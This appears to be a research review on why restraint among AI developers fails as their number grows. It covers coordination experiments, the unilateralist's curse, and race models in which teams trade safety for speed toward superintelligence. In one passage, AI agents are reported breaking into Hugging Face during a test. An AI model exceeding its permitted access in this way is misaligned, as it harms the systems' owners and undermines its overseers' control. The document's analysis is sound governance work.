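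Even going from two people to three made a large difference. The table suggests that restraint is unlikely even in a group as small as the five American frontier developers if its members have to guess what the others will do.

Whether holding back is an actor's best choice depends mainly on whether it has to guess what the others will do. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players did well when they took turns and could see earlier contributions, but they got only part of the way to the best outcome when they submitted sealed choices at the same time. AI developers are in between, since they can see only part of what their rivals do.

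### Starting small

Weber then tried to build a large cooperative group gradually, starting with two students and adding others, nearly always one at a time, until twelve were playing. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in every earlier round, and in three they had not. Five control groups began with all twelve members.

The lowest effort fell to 1 in all five control groups. It also fell to 1 in the three groups whose newcomers knew nothing of the past, by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three still had a lowest effort of 7 when they reached twelve members, a level that no control group ever reached. Three others had a lowest effort between 3 and 5, and the remaining three had fallen to 1. The sample is small, and the advantage over the control groups is only weakly significant when each group counts as one observation.

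Weber reports a later experiment in which a student "manager" decided how fast to add people to a group. All four managers added people too fast, and the lowest effort in their groups fell. Two of them started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached twelve members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

Careful AI developers could copy this by starting with two companies and admitting others once those two had a record of restraint. But Weber controlled when each player joined his groups, whereas a new AI developer can deploy as soon as it has something to sell. Weber's newcomers also had the same payoffs as everyone else and could not gain by defecting alone.

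In *When and Why*, a survey of such experiments, Devetag and Ortmann argue that researchers have made too much of the early failures. They expect failure to coordinate to be the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. In experiments they review, people did better when the best outcome paid more, when effort cost less, and when they could adjust their choices in small steps over many rounds. Two-way communication eliminated the failures in one set of two-player games. Some of these conditions exist in AI, where the main companies can talk to each other and loosen an agent's permissions a little at a time.

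Being free to choose partners can also help. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let players leave and merge groups, and large groups with efficient outcomes formed in most of the experiment's communities. Players earned more in larger groups, so they had a reason to join. A careful AI developer cannot avoid a careless one as easily, because their agents use the same internet and the two companies may sell to the same customers.

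In all these experiments, d is at or near 0. They show that people can fail to cooperate even when they have little or nothing to gain by defecting, and that small changes can sometimes help them cooperate. But they can't show that the same changes would work on an AI company that would earn more by defecting even if it fully trusted its rivals to hold back.

### When restraint can survive a defector

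Some harms may appear only once several actors have deployed agents. Security teams might, for example, be able to clean up after two careless companies but not after five. Restraint would then be a threshold public good, a shared benefit that exists only if enough actors contribute. If ten actors each independently hold back with probability 0.9, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten do and a 93 percent chance that at least eight do.

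If the group can tolerate two defectors, every actor would like to be one of them, since it would get both the shared benefit and its private gain. An actor has a strong reason to hold back only if it thinks the group would lose the shared benefit without its restraint.

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) compared a weakest-link rule with a more forgiving one in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. A student's first ten tokens cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the next ten cost 50 cents each. Each contributed token paid every group member 5 cents. If a group missed its threshold, each member lost €15.

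Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to give at least 15 tokens. Under the sum rule, the group had to give 150 in total, so it could succeed with two members giving nothing if the other eight averaged 18.75, but it couldn't succeed with three giving nothing. In other treatments, the students knew only a range for the threshold. The narrow range was 14 to 16 tokens each, or 140 to 160 in total, and the wide range was 10 to 20 each, or 100 to 200 in total. Each student made a nonbinding pledge before choosing. The table gives the average chance of success.

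| Rule | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Sum | 60% | 74% | 50% |

When the students knew the threshold, the stricter rule worked better. Under that rule, 99 percent gave at least 15 tokens, while under the sum rule 14 percent gave fewer and others often failed to make up the difference. Groups of ten did far better than in van Huyck and colleagues' game, partly because the stakes were more favourable. Giving 15 tokens cost a student €2.75 after their own return, while they stood to lose €15 if the group failed. By the formula above, a student needed to be only 18 percent confident in the other nine, compared with 50 percent in van Huyck and colleagues' game.

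The students could also make pledges. In an earlier round without pledges, only 30 percent of groups reached the known threshold under the weakest-link rule. Carlsson and colleagues found that students were more likely to keep a promise if the others had made similar ones. Such pledges help people who want to contribute if everyone else does. There is less reason to expect them to restrain an AI developer that would rather defect whatever the others promise.

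### Not knowing where the danger starts

Uncertainty about the threshold badly hurt the weakest-link groups, although it didn't reduce their average contribution. With the wide range of possible thresholds, 5 percent of students gave nothing, and other members couldn't make up the shortfall. Four in ten groups were certain to fail because at least one member had given less than the lowest possible threshold.

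Theory would suggest the opposite. Under the sum rule with the wide range, one more token raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. That is worth about 15 cents to the student who gives it, plus the 5-cent return, but each token after the first ten costs 50 cents, so cooperation should collapse. Under the weakest-link rule, a student who gives one token less than everyone else lowers the group's chance by about nine points, which is worth far more than the token. Each student should therefore match the others if they expect the others to contribute.

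Success did collapse in two earlier experiments with the sum rule, by Barrett and Dannenberg. Carlsson and colleagues report that it fell from 80 percent with a known threshold to 7 percent with a wide range and 0 with a narrow one. They suggest that their own results differed because their students were more inclined to keep their pledges. Another possible explanation is that Barrett and Dannenberg let people play five practice rounds, in which they could see how others behaved. Neither explanation is certain, so it is unclear how much uncertainty about the threshold harms groups that can tolerate a few defectors. For groups that need every member, Carlsson and colleagues' result is a clear warning, though it comes from a single experiment.

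Nobody knows how autonomous agents can be before the danger justifies holding back. If developers agreed only to avoid "dangerous autonomy", each would have to guess the limit, and one optimistic guess could break the agreement. They could instead agree on a definite rule, such as requiring a person to approve every payment an agent makes. Everyone would then know what the agreement required, as the students did when the threshold was exactly 15. The rule might still be too loose to prevent the harm, or so strict that V fell below d for a developer who would have accepted a milder one.

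### A holdout in the campaign against polio

Carlsson and colleagues cite the fight against contagious diseases as a real-world weakest-link problem. Eradication is the clearest example because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Smallpox vaccination had succeeded almost everywhere by the mid-1970s, but the world could not safely stop vaccinating until the last outbreaks ended, in Somalia in 1977.

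In 2003, leaders in several states of northern Nigeria stopped polio vaccination amid rumours that the vaccine made girls infertile. Kano state held out the longest. The virus spread from Nigeria to countries that had been free of it, as far away as Indonesia. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004, and Africa was declared free of wild polio in 2020.

Kano's refusal set back the shared goal, but other countries kept vaccinating. In the model, their r was small or even negative, since vaccinating protects a country's own children whatever its neighbours do. By contrast, an AI developer that holds back while a rival deploys benefits much less from its restraint. It may avoid accidents with its own agents, but it can lose customers to the rival and still suffer from the rival's accidents.

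Kano also had almost nothing to gain from refusing. Its leaders distrusted the vaccine, so reassurance about its safety could change their minds. Reassurance would have much less effect on a company that defects because it gains from defecting. And a country that refuses to join an eradication effort loses its power over other countries once the virus is gone, whereas an AI developer that holds back this year could still deploy the same agent next year.

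## Why does a break become likelier as actors multiply?

If restraint fails when any one actor defects, each additional actor makes failure more likely. Suppose each actor has a 5 percent chance of defecting in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them hold back for a year is 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of actors. It is 0.86 for 3 actors, 0.60 for 10 and 0.36 for 20. Additional years lower the chance in the same way, so five actors have a 0.36 chance of all holding back for four years. If the group can tolerate one defector, the chance that restraint holds among ten actors for one year rises from 0.60 to 0.91.

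The 5 percent figure is invented, and real actors' chances are neither equal nor independent. In the table, the average for ten actors stays at 5 percent, and only how the risk is spread among them changes.

| Each actor's chance of defecting | All hold back | At most one defects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent each, independently | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 10 percent each in half of all years, 0 in the rest | 0.67 | 0.87 |
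| 41 percent for one actor, 1 percent for each of the other nine | 0.54 | 0.96 |

A shared pressure, such as a recession or a military crisis, could produce the pattern in the middle row. Defections then cluster in bad years, so years with no defections become more common, but so do years with several. If one actor carries most of the risk instead, at least one defection a year becomes more likely, but the defector usually acts alone. The number of actors is only a rough guide to the chance of a break. Adding an eleventh actor to the top row would lower the 0.60 chance of no defections to 0.59 if the newcomer had a 1 percent chance of defecting, and to 0.35 if it had a 41 percent chance.

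Actors also react to what they see. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the same formula for a related problem, the risk that one of a developer's many AI systems causes a catastrophe. The developer would notice a failed attempt and might withdraw all its systems, so the risk would not stay the same for the rest. Similarly, a rival's early accident might frighten other developers into more restraint, though a profitable defection would tempt them to defect too.

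### Many honest estimates

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and sprays, so the planet cools. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the group takes it more often than is best, because the most optimistic actor decides.

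In their model, a step has a true value V\* to everyone combined. Each of N actors estimates V\* with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above 0. If F is the cumulative distribution of the error and V\* is negative, each actor wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*). The probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose releasing a new kind of AI agent has a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor makes the wrong choice if its error is above 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The last column of the table shows the results if better evidence halves the standard deviation.

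| Number of actors | At least one acts, error of 1 | At least one acts, error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

None of these actors is biased, and their average estimate would usually be close to the truth. But whether the release happens depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the bidder who most overestimates an item usually wins it and pays too much. The group would rarely miss a beneficial step. If the release were worth +1, the chance that all five actors would wrongly hold back would be one in ten thousand.

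Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting a few to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

AI developers are unlikely to make independent errors, because they read the same research and use many of the same tests. If half the variance in each error came from a shared source, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead would fall from 0.58 to 0.41 for five actors, and from 0.82 to 0.54 for ten. However, shared errors would also make the developers' agreement weaker evidence, since five developers who all trust the same flawed test may all wrongly conclude that a release is safe. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post critical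 of the idea, therefore recommends that people form their opinions separately but combine them before acting.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that an actor in this position should lower its chance of acting alone to a level at which, if everyone did the same, the group would act neither too often nor too rarely. They describe three models for doing this.

Under the collective deliberation model, the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five actors in the example averaged their estimates, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 0.58 to 0.01. But sharing takes time, and the actors may not know who else can act. The information may itself be dangerous, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts. AI developers also often treat the details of what their agents can do as trade secrets.

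Under the meta-rationality model, actors don't need to communicate. Each actor asks what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, and lowers the estimate accordingly. In Bostrom and colleagues' worked case, the true value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and an actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. With four actors and a true value of −1, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance of a harmful release from 0.50 to 0.09. A release worth +1 would still go ahead with probability 0.94. But the actors need to know roughly how many others could act, which is hard to judge when any programmer can build a scaffold.

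Under the moral deference model, actors keep their opinions but don't act on those opinions alone. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five decide, would lower the chance of a harmful release to 0.16, the same as for one actor. A majority vote would lower it to 0.03. American microbiologists practiced something like moral deference in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing.

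A vote works only if the losers accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider five countries, four of which would obey a vote while the fifth would go ahead regardless. They suggest that the four might fairly exclude the fifth, but that wouldn't stop it from acting. They also question whether only those able to act should vote, since millions of others may suffer the consequences.

### Learning from those who hold back

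Some actors may correct for the curse without following any principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that an actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts. Suppose releasing an agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and each company's impression is right 75 percent of the time. One company thinks its agent is safe but sees that four rivals have held back a similar one. If each rival would have released the agent on a good impression, the company should lower its confidence from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

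But once all five reason this way, nobody releases anything, and the company can learn nothing about its rivals' impressions from their inaction. It should then trust its own judgement again. The blog post resolves this circular reasoning by having actors randomise. By its formula, each of 15 actors should go ahead in only 15 percent of the cases where its impression is good.

If everyone followed their own impression, a harmful step would go ahead with probability 0.76 for 5 actors and 0.99 for 15. If they randomised, the probability would be 0.43 for both groups, which almost removes the effect of numbers but is still a poor result. A majority vote would bring it down to 0.02 for 15 actors. In real cases, the others' restraint is also hard to interpret, because a rival may have no finished agent or may be using one privately.

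*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) considers actors who share the same goals, are equally likely to see any piece of evidence and cannot communicate. It proves that if they all follow the strategy that works best when everyone uses it, no actor can improve the outcome by changing its own strategy alone. Such a group wouldn't need anyone to enforce restraint, unlike the companies in the payoff model that gain by defecting.

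It's unclear how many people reason this well. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites research that found impressively rational bidding by firms in US federal auctions. But *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that people in a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman bid 3.78 on average. Correct reasoning about the winner's curse called for about 3.00, and even people who ignored the curse completely would be expected to bid only 3.56. When winning wasn't bad news about the item's value, people bid 2.03, close to the correct 2.00, so a general tendency to bid high doesn't explain the result. AI developers may be more like these people than like the firms, because they have little experience of releasing agents at each new level of autonomy.

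### When one actor can block

If a step needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic actor decides instead. Suppose five developers must all sign an agreement to hold back, the agreement would be worth +1 to the group, and the developers' errors are the same as before. The probability that at least one wrongly refuses is 0.58, or 0.82 if ten must sign. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council, though they accept that many vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes.

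An agreement can also fail after it has formed. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) notes that agreements between sovereign parties need every party's signature to begin but almost always let a single party withdraw, as the Paris Agreement on climate change does. A developer that undervalues restraint can therefore keep an agreement from starting or leave it later.

Within a single product, requiring an agent to have permission at every layer helps restraint, because any layer can block it. If the model developer, the scaffold builder and the deploying firm each wrongly approve with probability 0.16, independently of the others, all three do so with probability 0.004. But a greater choice of suppliers can undo most of this protection. If there are five interchangeable companies of each kind, and anyone who is refused can try another, the chance that someone can find one of each kind that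 approves is 0.19.

### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their own principle would have made the world better in the past, because dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues who could have leaked them presumably disapproved.

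*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds cases such as Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back too much. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform, without realising it, about as much as they need to in order to avoid the curse.

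Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures. They also suggest that earlier generations were so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. Ellsberg might pass their test if the imagined vote included the public. These replies are plausible, but they make the principle harder to use, since an actor must first know how conformist its group is. Competition between AI companies rewards those that release first, so too much conformity seems a smaller worry among them than in the past cases.

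In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) raise another objection, that the principle could help powerful groups do harm. Their example is a criminal cartel that any one of several mafia bosses could destroy by withdrawing. Similarly, a few AI companies that learned to defer to each other might use that habit to keep prices high.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions usually deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. He makes exceptions for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. He also doubts that regulators could withdraw a very popular product that hurt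 one large group, for instance by automating an entire profession.

His drug example suggests that acting alone is much easier to defend when someone can reverse the step before it does serious damage. If a company loosens an AI agent's permissions on its own servers, it can tighten them after the first signs of trouble, and everyone learns from the attempt. But it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

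### Error and private gain

The curse can arise even when no one profits from acting, but many actors do profit, and better information affects them differently. Suppose the true value of a release to everyone combined is still −1, but an actor goes ahead if its estimate of that value plus its own private gain is above 0. The table shows the chance that a single actor goes ahead.

| Private gain | Error of 1 | Error of 0.5 | No error |
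|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1 |

An actor that stands to make a small private gain goes ahead by mistake more often because it needs less optimism to act, but it still holds back if it has good information. With a gain of 1.5, the actor goes ahead even if it knows exactly how much harm it will do. Better information then makes defection more likely, because the actor no longer holds back from an exaggerated fear of the harm.

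Geoengineering is so cheap that one country that felt threatened could do it for everybody. The economist Martin Weitzman calls this a "free driver" problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012). In his model, a supermajority vote produces the best result for the group. A laboratory experiment, *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), found that players did more geoengineering than was efficient and were worse off as a result. They lost more when they could also counteract each other, and losses were worse with several players than with two. Larger groups can therefore have more trouble with conflicting interests as well as with honest mistakes.

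Decisions about AI agents involve both error and private gain. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from its agents breaking into Hugging Face during a test, so the break-in looks mainly like an error, and warnings from other laboratories' tests might have prevented it. An independent developer who gives away a scaffold with no approval steps may also simply have misjudged the danger. Private gain is the likelier explanation when a firm replaces a department with agents, because the firm can usually see what it saves. In the economic model of layoffs described earlier, firms automated too much even with perfect information. Private gain is also the likelier explanation when a company cuts a safety test short because a rival is about to release.

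Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the decision rests solely on each developer's judgement. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* acknowledges that the risks at the frontier may be unfamiliar, so honest estimates could vary widely. Separate decisions based on varying estimates are the conditions for the curse. But money is also involved. Microsoft's 2026 letter on open-weight models argued that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, and Microsoft also sells the cloud computing that such models can run on. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has taken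 over the debate.

An actor's interests can also distort its estimate. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether creating horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, in a laboratory was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Michigan Public (2018) reports that a pharmaceutical executive hoped to use horsepox to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. He may sincerely have thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but his company also stood to gain if he was right. Anthropic likewise judged it safe to let Claude Code run without asking for each approval, and had a commercial reason to do so. An outsider can't easily tell how much each consideration contributed to these decisions.

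Better information can sometimes show an actor that a private gain it expected was never real. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country pauses out of self-interest once it thinks losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. The paper uses a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It cites surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, so better evidence could settle a lot of disagreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a harder case, in which actors think coming second would be infinitely bad and drop their safeguards even though a catastrophe would harm them too. Better evidence about the danger of AI would not restrain them unless they also came to think they could survive coming second.

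## Do more rivals make an AI race less safe?

In most models of AI races, adding rivals makes everyone less careful, though the effect is sometimes small and occasionally reverses. Actors in these models choose both whether to go ahead and how careful to be, and less careful actors move faster.

### Skill, risk and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect the risk of disaster.

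A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 4, differences in skill can be worth up to four times as much, but if μ is far below 1, dropping precautions decides the race.

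Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Each of n teams then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it also causes a disaster slightly more often in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

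s = μ / (e × n),

and teams take full precautions if μ is at least e × n. The number of teams affects only the cost. A team that expects to win one race in ten gives up little by being careless, because its carelessness matters only if it wins.

When each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team always wins, and weaker teams take fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. The leader can raise its safety level to that lead divided by e, up to full precautions, before the second team would gain by taking risks to overtake it. With μ at 4, the average lead is 1.33 for two teams and 0.67 for five, so the leader has less room to be careful when there are more teams.

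The next table applies their formulas to the case where μ is 4 and gives the probability of a disaster.

| What teams know | Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Only their own | 1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
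| Everyone's | 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

In this model, more hostile teams take more risks and, more surprisingly, so do better-informed ones. Two fully hostile teams have no chance of disaster if they know neither team's capability, but a 23 percent chance if they know each other's. Ignorance of all capabilities is always safest. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. With the importance of skill (μ) and enmity (e) both at 0.5, two teams have a 78 percent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and a 67 percent chance if both capabilities are public.

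### When an extra team matters little

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, extra teams add no risk until enmity times the number of teams (e × n) exceeds μ. When μ is 4, up to four teams can race safely under full enmity (e = 1), and up to eight can if enmity is 0.5.

An extra team also adds little risk when the race is already very dangerous. If μ is 0.1 and enmity is 1, uninformed teams have a 95 percent chance of disaster when there are two of them and 98 percent when there are five. An extra team adds little risk in a crowded race too. With μ at 1, a third team raises the chance from 50 to 67 percent, while an eleventh raises it only from 90 to 91 percent.

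An extra team can even reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, as in the fourth row of the table. A disaster then requires a weak winner, which is less likely with more teams because all of them would have to be weak. But each team also becomes more careless as its chance of winning falls, and with enough teams this outweighs the benefit.

An additional rival therefore reduces safety most when teams are still fairly careful but could win by being less so. Nobody has measured μ or e for today's frontier developers, so it is hard to say whether they are in that position. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which more of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed when more firms divide it. This agrees with most of the results in the table.

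### A race in many rounds

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game in which two companies choose every round and can react to each other. A company that plays safe advances one step, and one that plays unsafe advances 1.5 steps. Each company also earns points every round.

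| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or 50 if the two are tied. But a company that wins or ties may lose everything it has earned. The chance of this is the fraction of rounds in which it played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, m, that the experimenters set. A company that finishes behind always keeps its points.

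Suppose a company must play either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. If both play safe, each earns 59 points on average. If both play unsafe, each earns 68(1 − m), where m is the maximum risk. If only one plays unsafe, it earns 121.6(1 − m) and its rival earns 5.4. When m is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to play unsafe. Between about 0.515 and 0.921, both playing safe is also an equilibrium, and above that it is the only one. But both companies would do better playing safe once m passes 0.132, so between 0.132 and 0.515 self-interest leads them into a race that makes both worse off.

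These thresholds hold only for the two fixed strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han also consider companies that open with either a safe or an unsafe move and then copy their rival's last move. Always playing safe is then not an equilibrium at any risk level they study, because a rival can play unsafe once, copy the safe company from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one unsafe move carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, the only equilibria are unsafe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to open safe and then copy each other, so they stay safe if each is ready to respond to an unsafe move with one of its own.

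*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to as many as five companies. Each round, the companies divide a pot of 4 points in proportion to the steps they take, and each safe company loses 1 point. The final prize is still 100 points, split equally among companies tied for the lead. Repeating the calculation for two fixed strategies under these rules shows how the threshold for restraint changes.

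| Companies | Points each earns per round if all play safe | Prize each gets if all play safe | Lowest maximum risk at which "all safe" is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 33 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 20 | 0.83 |

A maximum risk of 60 percent is enough to make restraint possible between two companies but not among three. This is mostly because companies that all play safe split the prize. Five would get 20 points each, while one that plays unsafe alone can take all 100. With three or more companies, everyone playing unsafe is also an equilibrium at any maximum risk, because a company that plays safe alone can't earn more than zero.

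### How people and language models raced

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs for a prize worth £2 and could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

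The theory predicted a much sharper change. In the evolutionary version of the model, where higher-earning strategies spread by imitation, Pham and colleagues calculate that unsafe play should be 99 percent at low risk, 98 percent at moderate risk and 2 percent at high risk. People were more careful than that at low and moderate risk, and far less careful at high risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that choices in a separate gambling task would predict how often people played unsafe. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simpler regressions, an opponent's unsafe move more than doubled the odds of playing unsafe. The effect was smaller and just short of statistical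 significance in another regression that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

The evidence for "falling behind", the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. Being ahead made people less likely to play unsafe if both players had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. All the races had two players, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding a third. If people respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves, each extra player is another person who could start such an exchange.

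Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. For larger groups, they ran 180 races with two OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself.

| Share of unsafe moves | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
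|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model's rate of unsafe play rose steadily as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano's increase from two companies to three looks large, since it played unsafe only about 55 percent of the time against a single rival, but the two-player races came from a separate set of runs. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing any of these differences to group size alone. Adding companies also lengthens the prompt and changes the payoffs. With five companies, playing safe together loses points every round.

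The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the number of companies. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models tested this way. These results are weak evidence about how competing companies would behave, and neither experiment isolates the effect of adding another company to the race.

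### When self-interest is enough

Two theory papers from 2026 examine when fear of disaster alone would restrain racers. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which harms both states.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both race if the harm from a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the two cut-offs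 would drop to 0.8 and 5.9. When the states are unequally capable, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The preprint concludes that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because concern about losing control is rising. Its evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls, a summit declaration and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that governments take the danger more seriously than they once did, but not that any government thinks the harm from a disaster would be several times greater than the benefit of winning.

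The paper leaves games with more than two states to future work. It predicts that extra players would make a moratorium harder, but infers this from *Racing to the Precipice* and doesn't prove it. One reason to agree is that a state in the middle range must be confident that every rival will pause, as in the four-payoff model. If a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, the state needs to be 79 percent confident. If each rival is independently 90 percent likely to pause, the chance that all of them pause is above 79 percent with two rivals but below it with three. This assumes that the payoffs would stay the same with more states, which they might not.

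In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

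The result depends on λ, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike during an all-out race.

| Danger of racing | Outcome for two firms level with safety research | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They cannot sustain restraint | λ below 0.5 |
| λ between the two cut-offs | They may race or hold back, depending on what each expects | λ from 0.5 to 1 |
| λ above (1 − g)α | They can hold back, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium | λ above 1 |

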